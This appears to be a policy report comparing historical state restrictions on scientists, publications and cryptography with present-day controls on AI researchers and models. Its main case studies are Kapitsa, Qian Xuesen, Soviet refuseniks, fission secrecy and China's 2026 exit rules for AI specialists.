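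The state had kept Kapitsa from leaving, but his laboratory was still in England. He studied matter in very strong magnetic fields and at very low temperatures, using machines he had largely designed himself. Without them, he could do almost no experiments for more than a year, and he considered switching to physiology. In December 1934 the government founded the Institute for Physical Problems for him in Moscow. It then paid about £30,000 for his Cambridge equipment, which his mentor Ernest Rutherford agreed to release once it was clear that Kapitsa would not return.

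The Soviet Union benefited from its investment in Kapitsa. In 1937 he found that liquid helium flows almost without friction when it is cold enough. He named this property superfluidity and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He also developed a cheaper way to produce liquid oxygen, which Soviet industry needed during the Second World War, and used his standing with the leadership to get the theoretical physicist Lev Landau out of prison. Britain lost these benefits, but research in the field continued there. Two researchers in Cambridge, working in the laboratory that the Royal Society had built for Kapitsa, discovered superfluidity independently and published their results in the same issue of *Nature* as his.

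There was also a limit to what the state could make Kapitsa do. In 1945 it put him on the committee in charge of building an atomic bomb. He quarrelled with its head, the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria, complained about him to Stalin, and left within months. In 1946 he lost his institute, and for years he continued his experiments at his country house. He got the institute back after Stalin's death. The government, which had stopped him from leaving in 1934, didn't let him travel to the West again until 1965.

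### Qian Xuesen, kept in the United States

Qian Xuesen's detention ended in the opposite way, with the United States sending him to China, the country it feared. Qian had come from China to study in 1935, became one of America's leading experts on rockets and jet flight, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He advised the American military during the Second World War and questioned captured German rocket scientists for it. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

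In June 1950 the authorities withdrew Qian's security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Without a clearance he could no longer do much of his work, and he made plans to take his family to China. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who knew him, warned the immigration service that Qian knew too much to be allowed to leave. Officials ordered him to stay, seized the books and papers he had packed, and jailed him for about two weeks, but they never charged him with spying.

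The government issued the order under wartime rules that let it stop a foreigner from leaving if the departure would harm American interests, and it cited Qian's technical knowledge as the concern. The immigration service was also trying to deport him as a former Communist, and in 1951 it ruled that he was deportable. For the next four years, Qian was under orders both to leave the country and to remain in it. He had to stay within Los Angeles County and report to officials regularly. He went on teaching at the California Institute of Technology, moved to subjects that needed no clearance, and wrote a textbook on control theory. The government also barred more than a hundred other Chinese students and scholars with technical training from leaving.

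Diplomacy led the United States to lift the order against Qian in August 1955, as American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva to discuss the citizens each side was holding. He sailed for China in September and the next year became head of its new missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960. It tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

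Qian seems to have left because he lost his clearance, and detention delayed his departure by five years. He had applied for citizenship, so he was presumably planning to stay, although he had an ageing father in China and might have gone back eventually. Five years of confinement must have made him less likely to decide to stay. Kimball himself later called the treatment of Qian a terrible mistake.

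The delay did have some value. American missiles advanced quickly between 1950 and 1955, and Qian took no part in that secret work, so what he remembered was going out of date by the time he left. But China needed him less for American secrets than for his ability to train engineers, choose between designs and persuade leaders to pay for them, which remained useful. China also probably couldn't have begun a serious missile programme in 1950, when it was at war in Korea and had hardly any aircraft industry. The Soviet missiles and advisers that got the programme started came only in the later 1950s. Qian's five years of detention probably delayed the programme by much less than five years.

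### Soviet exit visas and closed cities

After Stalin's death, the Soviet ban on leaving became a routine administrative process. Every citizen needed an exit visa, and officials could refuse one because the applicant had known state secrets. For decades they published no clear definition of a secret and no limit on how long a refusal could last. The system became notorious in the 1970s, when large numbers of Soviet Jews applied to emigrate and those refused became known as refuseniks.

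Applicants could wait many years to leave the Soviet Union. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied in 1970 and left in 1987. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, applied in 1971 and left in early 1988. By then, anything secret that either had known was at least 16 years old. Jewish emigration peaked at about 51,000 people in 1979 and fell below 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s, when campaigners counted roughly 11,000 refuseniks. Secrecy was only one of the official grounds for refusal, and emigration totals followed relations with Washington more closely than changes in what applicants knew.

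Refusing to let scientists leave also hurt the state, because those who applied usually lost their jobs and the state lost their work. Some of them held research seminars in private flats. In 1972 the government began charging emigrants for their higher education, which could come to many years' pay. It stopped collecting the charge the following year under pressure from the US Congress.

The Soviet Union went further for its most sensitive work and built closed cities. From 1946 it put its nuclear weapons designers in Sarov, a town east of Moscow that it fenced off, removed from public maps and renamed Arzamas-16. Nine other nuclear cities followed. Visitors needed permits, and in the early years residents of some cities couldn't leave even for a holiday. In return, residents had better housing and food than other Soviet citizens. Aschenbrenner's secure site for a few hundred researchers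 and the guarded zone around a nuclear plant in *AI 2027* are smaller versions of the same idea.

The closed cities kept people from leaving for more than 40 years, and no leading weapons designer is known to have defected from one. This depended on the state being able to pay its scientists well and watch everyone else. When the Soviet Union collapsed, workers in the nuclear cities went unpaid for months. In 1992 Russian officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia soon set up a centre in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research, on the theory that salaries would keep them at home more reliably than guards would.

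Russia kept a milder form of the Soviet exit rules. A 1996 law lets the government bar people who have had access to important secrets from going abroad for up to five years, and a commission can extend that to ten. Russia has also kept the Soviet Union's closed nuclear cities closed.

### How AI differs

If a government stopped AI researchers from leaving today, a thief could still run stolen model weights without their help. Britain didn't have this problem in 1783, because the spinning mule in Philadelphia was useless without a mechanic. Researchers abroad can also learn much of what they need from papers and code, whereas manufacturers once needed a person like Slater to teach them. Travel restrictions would mostly protect unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and why, and the judgement to choose the next one.

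Engineers who are barred from leaving a country can still share their expertise by advising a foreign laboratory online, and they can do so for years. The Soviet Union's exit rules were effective partly because it also opened letters, tapped telephones and kept photocopiers under lock. An exit ban is easier to adopt than those controls on communication, but a democracy that adopted only the ban would still let expertise leave online.

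Researchers' dependence on equipment could help a government that wants to keep their skills from rivals. Slater could rebuild Arkwright's machines with the help of local craftsmen, but a researcher who leaves for a country without large computing clusters is more like Kapitsa in 1934, who had the knowledge to do important work but lacked the equipment. Exit bans may therefore matter most against a rival that has plenty of computing power and lacks only ideas, and least where chip controls already work.

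Many researchers in leading American laboratories also grew up abroad, so for them an American exit ban would resemble Qian's case rather than Slater's. They have families, and often job offers, in other countries. A ban would hold those already in the United States, but the effect the Commons committee noticed in 1824 could keep away both foreign students and engineers, who would fear being trapped, and American citizens abroad, who would fear being unable to leave again.

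The pace of the field makes long detention harder to justify. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, five years of progress would cut the computing power needed for the same performance roughly 180-fold. The secrets of an engineer held for as long as Qian would be badly out of date by the time of release. A waiting period of a year or two would protect most of the secrets worth protecting, although the engineer would still leave with their talent.

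## What happened when states restricted scientific papers and code?

An exit ban has limited use if researchers can publish what they know, so states have also tried to restrict papers and code. American physicists, and later the US government, kept nuclear research secret from 1940. The United States tried to control cryptography, the science of secret codes, from the 1970s. In 2011 and 2012, American and Dutch officials tried to restrict research on bird flu. Secrecy lasted longest in nuclear physics, but the Soviet Union still tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

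### Nuclear physics

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently moved to England to escape the Nazis, began to think about nuclear chain reactions. If an atom hit by one particle released two, those two could hit other atoms and release four, and so on, releasing enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

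In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about the discovery of fission, in which a uranium atom splits after a neutron hits it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that fission could sustain a chain reaction and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that chain reactions might make extremely dangerous bombs possible. He promised to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. No cable had come by March, when Joliot-Curie's team reported that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

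Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to wait. Szilard's group then proposed a wider scheme in which authors would still send papers to journals, so the date would prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and several American laboratories agreed, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

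Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years away. He also expected somebody to break the agreement, in which case his team would lose the credit for its discoveries and perhaps its funding for research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were behind the plan. An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the main result, so secrecy seemed too late. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

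The outbreak of war that September changed many physicists' minds. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but the United States was still neutral, and its government left censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. He thought young physicists should receive extra pay for staying silent, because they had not yet established their reputations.

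In the spring of 1940, Szilard also got Columbia to withhold a measurement by Fermi and a colleague showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made carbon suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in the kind of reactor physicists had in mind. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. German physicists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American figure might have corrected their mistake, so the secret was valuable largely because of an error that nobody at Columbia could have counted on. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for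 other reasons.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got journals to withhold fission research, as Szilard had wanted. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940. That June, two Berkeley physicists published a crucial step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Breit wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by post, then released it or held it back. Authors could expect their work to be printed eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

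Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission, without any government involvement. In early 1941 the *Physical Review* received two papers on the discovery of plutonium and held them until after the war (APS News, 2024). The censors later extended the system to other fields. *Time* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret.

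Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked a year earlier. German troops were overrunning France, so physicists could now see the danger. The main foreign laboratories had already stopped publishing fission research, so an American who withheld results was less likely to lose credit to a rival. Nearly every important American physics paper also passed through one editor's office.

But other countries could learn from the silence. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), quotes the historian David Holloway on the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who searched American and British journals in early 1942 and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and other leading names had disappeared from print. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too. That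 October, the physicist Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet project.

The US Army took over the American bomb project in 1942 and imposed much stricter secrecy, but Soviet agents recruited several people inside it, including scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory (Pruitt 2021). Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the stolen information. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and they did the work independently. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project by 1945 but felt no urgency to speed up their own until the United States had used the bomb. Secrecy rules could not hide the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved to everyone that a bomb was possible.

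After World War II, Congress had to decide how much nuclear knowledge to keep secret. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left basic science free and let officials restrict only related technical information. Then news broke of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. In April 1946, McMahon's committee dropped the distinction between basic science and technical information and added a secrecy provision that *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian's blog Restricted Data, calls "draconian".

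The resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This data stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but officials treated Restricted Data as "born classified". On their reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without government money or secret documents, would create a state secret by writing it down.

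In a report quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, the senators who approved the law said that secrecy gave only temporary protection and described the secrets as facts of nature that other nations "can and will discover". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, although The New York Review of Books notes that many Western officials in 1945 had expected it to need many more years. Espionage probably saved it one or two years, an estimate that MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, attributes to historians and Russian physicists. Much of the time the Soviet Union still needed went into finding uranium and building reactors and chemical plants, which it would have had to do even with complete American blueprints.

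In 1954 Congress rewrote the law, partly because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The new law let them see some Restricted Data if they followed the commission's security rules, but kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, had worked out the design for the magazine. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the restricted information in the article, and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in a Macmillan textbook.

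The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, but it did not keep the information secret. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009) recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter that the Madison *Press Connection* published in September. The next day, the Justice Department dropped its case, along with a restraining order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on the case, and no higher court had ruled on whether the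 secrecy law was constitutional.

By then the government was trying to suppress ideas that an outsider could piece together, but it still firmly controlled the materials. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a reader of Morland's article was no closer to having a weapon.

### Cryptography

In the mid-1970s, governments still bought most encryption equipment and employed most of the experts. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted to keep it that way. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key and now protects commerce on the internet. A declassified NSA history, quoted in Stanford's alumni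 magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), shows that the agency regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had invented it without access to any secrets.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing research on encryption could break weapons export rules. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present more work. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

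Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court convicted him. He also advised against letting Hellman's two students present their own papers, because a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. The students gave up their talks because of a letter that had no legal force, and stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action.

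The NSA had stronger legal authority when inventors applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later he received an order that threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the Patent Office did not explain the order or tell him how long it would last. Inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

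After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. The House Committee on Government Operations found that such orders were rare. In fiscal year 1979, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried security markings. The committee also found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

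Inman wanted a law on cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, but the proposal was "dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA's history. He settled for voluntary review. In 1980 the American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, which the author could refuse.

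By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. Wallerstein reports that neither side was entirely happy. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared voluntary review would lead to compulsion. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while a journal was considering it. The system lasted about a decade. Inman later said it "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for cryptography.

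The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it wouldn't pay for parts of his project because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would classify his work. The foundation eventually gave him a grant.

By the 1980s the US government had little hope of controlling research, but it could still control products. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that American law treated encryption as a munition. A company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer, and getting one could take weeks or months. Computer companies sold through dealers, so they often did not know who the final customer was.

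In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and in early 1996 the government dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision was influenced by a book in which MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read. Officials did not try to stop the book. They claimed they could restrict source code in electronic form, but avoided claiming they could restrict the same code on paper.

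Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by key length. In 1992 they agreed to quickly approve certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's standard for unclassified data, would take the same computer 65,536 times as long, or more than 5,000 years. But computers were improving quickly, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. Customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

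The government relaxed its controls in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department. It then let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In 1998 it let companies export most 56-bit products without that promise. Under new rules in January 2000, companies could export most mass-market products with keys of any length after a single government review, and programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. Six months later, after the European Union freed its own trade in encryption, the United States stopped requiring licences for exports to EU members and several other countries.

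Growing commerce and the supply of encryption from abroad made the old export rules too expensive to keep. In 1950 an export ban on encryption cost American companies almost nothing, because hardly any private customers wanted it. By the 1990s a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Companies could have sold strong encryption at home and a weak version elsewhere, but maintaining two versions was expensive, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone. This suited the NSA for a while, but as banks and shops moved online, American customers needed better protection too.

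Refusing a US company an export licence no longer kept encryption from foreign buyers, who could get it from European and Asian companies. Open-source software weakened the controls further, because an American could publish a program without encryption and programmers abroad could add it. The US government was also a large customer. It wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to develop if they couldn't export it.

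In 1996 a sixteen-member panel convened at Congress's request published the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Thirteen of the members had received security clearances. According to Diffie and Landau, the report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. By 1999 a bill to loosen the rules had passed all five House committees that considered it. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, announced the new policy that September, before the full House could vote. A free-speech challenge to the controls was also moving through the courts.

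Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports, and Diffie had helped invent the technology. Even so, they concede that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for about forty years. Inman gave Corrigan-Gibbs another explanation for part of that delay. He said strong systems had become available, but there was "no demand" for them outside governments, so the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He also said he would now want companies to get strong encryption quickly, to protect their secrets from foreign theft.

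### A rule for fundamental research

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about whether open American science was helping the Soviet Union. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that very little of the leaked technology came from universities. According to a later National Academies summary, the panel also found that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

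President Ronald Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189, which he signed in September 1985. Under the directive, fundamental research, the openly published science that export licensing also exempts, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work, the government should classify it. The directive was meant to prevent a middle category of research that is unclassified but that scientists may not freely discuss. Later administrations reaffirmed it, although a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

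### Bird flu

In 2011, research from two laboratories did not fit neatly into either of the directive's categories. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did the same with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects, and neither was classified.

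That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, asked the two teams and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce its request. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind to allow time for debate. They extended the pause, and it lasted a year.

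The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to people who needed them. Health officials wanted to check wild viruses for the same mutations, and vaccine researchers wanted to know what to prepare for. Nobody found a practical way to decide who around the world qualified and to stop them from passing the details on. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard from the researchers. Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board then reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, about six months after the board's original request.

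The Dutch government had legal powers that the American board lacked. It treated sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export under European rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, but then applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012. His employer still challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled for the government and read the exemption for basic scientific research narrowly. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

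The researchers' pause held for longer than the officials' request because it was much easier to organise. Few laboratories could do such work safely, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on a handful of public funders. The pause didn't stop the field permanently. In May 2013, a team in Harbin, China, reported hybrid flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs.

### How AI compares

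| Field | Who had the knowledge | Scarce materials | Commercial value | Foreign capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics, 1940 | A small community of physicists | Uranium; later, huge plants to make bomb material | Little as yet | Strong in several countries |
| Cryptography, 1990s | Programmers in many countries | None | High and rising | Strong in Europe and Asia |
| Bird flu, 2011 | A few specialist laboratories | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Low, apart from vaccines | A few countries |
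| Advanced AI, 2026 | Thousands of researchers; many more can use open models | Large clusters of AI chips for training | Very high | Strong in China |

Finished AI models resemble encryption software more than anything in nuclear physics. They are easy to copy, businesses everywhere want them, and foreign developers can supply good substitutes. If the United States banned American companies from selling or releasing their models abroad, many customers would turn to Chinese open-weight models. The companies would have the same complaint software companies had in the 1990s, with far more money at stake.

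Training a frontier model is different because governments can restrict the chips it needs, much as they restricted plutonium more successfully than articles about it. But thousands of private companies want AI chips, whereas none wanted plutonium in the 1940s. Commercial pressure would therefore work against controls on chips as well as on finished models.

However, commercial interests could help a government keep training methods secret. Joliot-Curie's team needed publications to win credit and funding, but an AI company can make money from its methods without telling anyone how they work, so officials would mostly have to stop spies and departing staff from leaking them. University researchers still build their careers on publications and would have the same reasons to resist as the cryptographers did. A ban would also deprive AI safety researchers of some details they need, as redaction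 would have done to people preparing for a flu pandemic.

Physicists accepted censorship in 1940 because they were afraid, and a sudden AI breakthrough might frighten AI researchers into something similar. But the physicists who joined Breit's scheme also agreed on who the enemy was. AI researchers come from many countries, including China, and those most worried about AI often fear the technology itself more than a rival state. Every rival would also learn from a striking public demonstration that the breakthrough was possible, as they did from Hiroshima.

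AI papers would be much harder to review than cryptography papers were. Wallerstein attributed the success of the NSA's voluntary system to unusual conditions. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject well enough to judge their work. In AI, the NeurIPS conference alone received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025.

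Reviewers can also miss the papers that matter most. The Berkeley physicists did not realise in 1940 that they had published a step towards a bomb. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA approved the research grant that led to RSA because the proposal was too general for its reviewers to spot the threat. Google's researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text, so a censor would have had little reason to stop them.

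## How far has China restricted AI specialists and the release of AI models?

China has put tighter controls on its AI specialists than on the models they build. By September 2026, according to news reports, some of the country's leading AI researchers and executives, and some of their spouses and children, needed official permission to go abroad. Most Chinese laboratories were still publishing model weights for anyone to download, although the government was considering limits on that.

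### From travel advice to travel permission

China restricted some citizens' travel long before it worried about AI. The controls mostly applied to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics, according to *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies, so the controls didn't cover most of their staff.

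That began to change in early 2025. In January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower price. In March officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because they feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). The same month, the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026 instead, so it isn't clear when an informal practice there became a policy.

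On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to anonymous sources, who said the rule covered people doing advanced AI work that the government considered strategically important. Startup founders, researchers and executives were affected, though heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* notes that nobody outside knew how widely the rule applied in the industry. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) repeated the report but could not immediately verify it.

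The Next Web adds that senior researchers were surrendering their passports to their employers. An engineer whose employer holds their passport can't travel abroad, even if no official has forbidden the trip. In an analysis of Chinese exit law, the lawyers Song and Guan (2026) distinguish this custody, an internal matter between an organisation and its staff, from a formal restriction that border officers enforce. They are writing about public officials, but the distinction matters for AI staff too, because an engineer without a formal order has no decision to appeal.

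Bloomberg reported in a second article on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. Two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the rule, and officials reportedly planned to add more people to the list over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). 黃 points out that Bloomberg did not describe a blanket ban, and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list.

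Officials have not publicly explained the family rule, but it probably makes them more willing to let an executive travel, because someone with a spouse and children in Beijing has a strong reason to come home. Unlike the Soviet exit-visa system, China's system restricts selected individuals, so the state can let almost everyone else travel freely.

### What the 2026 regulation says

On 31 July 2026, between the two Bloomberg reports, the government published a regulation on exit and entry. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced that Premier Li Qiang had signed it and that it would take effect on 15 September. Many of its 19 articles cover ordinary matters, such as safety warnings for tourists and the registration of visa agents.

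Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's translation, lists three groups of Chinese citizens whom officials may stop from leaving the country. Two are people who have served administrative detention for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, and people who have committed offences abroad that endanger national security and interests. The third is citizens who violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The clause doesn't name AI or any other industry.

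For the first two groups, a ban lasts between six months and three years. The technology clause sets no minimum or maximum, so a ban could in principle last indefinitely, as Soviet refusals could. The commerce ministry and other national departments can impose the ban, and immigration officers enforce it, so Ryuta Hamamoto, who writes about trade controls for a Japanese software company, calls the clause an enforcement tool for export control. In *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (2026), he finds no equivalent in American or Japanese export rules, which apply when someone shares controlled technology, not when someone who knows it leaves the country.

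Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The article doesn't specify what form redress takes. A threat to technological security could easily count as a national security matter, so the exception might cover many of the cases in which an AI researcher would most want an explanation. Hamamoto suggests that someone might not learn of a ban until they reach the airport.

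The regulation does not create the approval system that Bloomberg described. Bloomberg's sources discussed that system two months before the government published the regulation, and they said it applied to people because of their work. Song and Guan write that officials may not use the technology clause against someone merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving. On their reading, the clause should not stop a DeepSeek researcher who has broken no rule from traveling.

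| | Technology clause of the regulation | Approval system described by anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Chinese citizens who violate export-control or technology-trade rules | Leading AI researchers, founders and executives, including at private companies |
| Reason | The violation may endanger industrial or technological security | Officials consider the person's work strategically important |
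| Effect | Officials may forbid the person to leave | The person must get approval before travelling |
| Length | No limit stated | Unknown |
| Families | Not mentioned | Some spouses and children need approval |
| Notice | In writing, unless it could affect national security or a criminal case | Agencies tell the people concerned |

The approval system may rest on older law. China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets national departments stop a citizen from leaving if they might endanger national security and interests, and it doesn't require a violation. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control organisation, concludes that Article 4 of the new regulation gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a threat to national security, even if nobody has broken an export rule. But the wording of the technology clause better fits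 Song and Guan's narrower reading.

The two readings may lead to similar results in practice, because it is easy to break a technology export rule by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, a portable device or a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology. For example, an engineer at a Chinese laboratory might explain a training method to a former classmate in Singapore over a video call. If the method is on the control list and the engineer has no licence, the call could be the violation that justifies an exit ban.

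Nobody yet knows how strictly officials will use the clause. By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying it and no reported case of its use. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities could define security and criminal activity vaguely and easily change the definitions.

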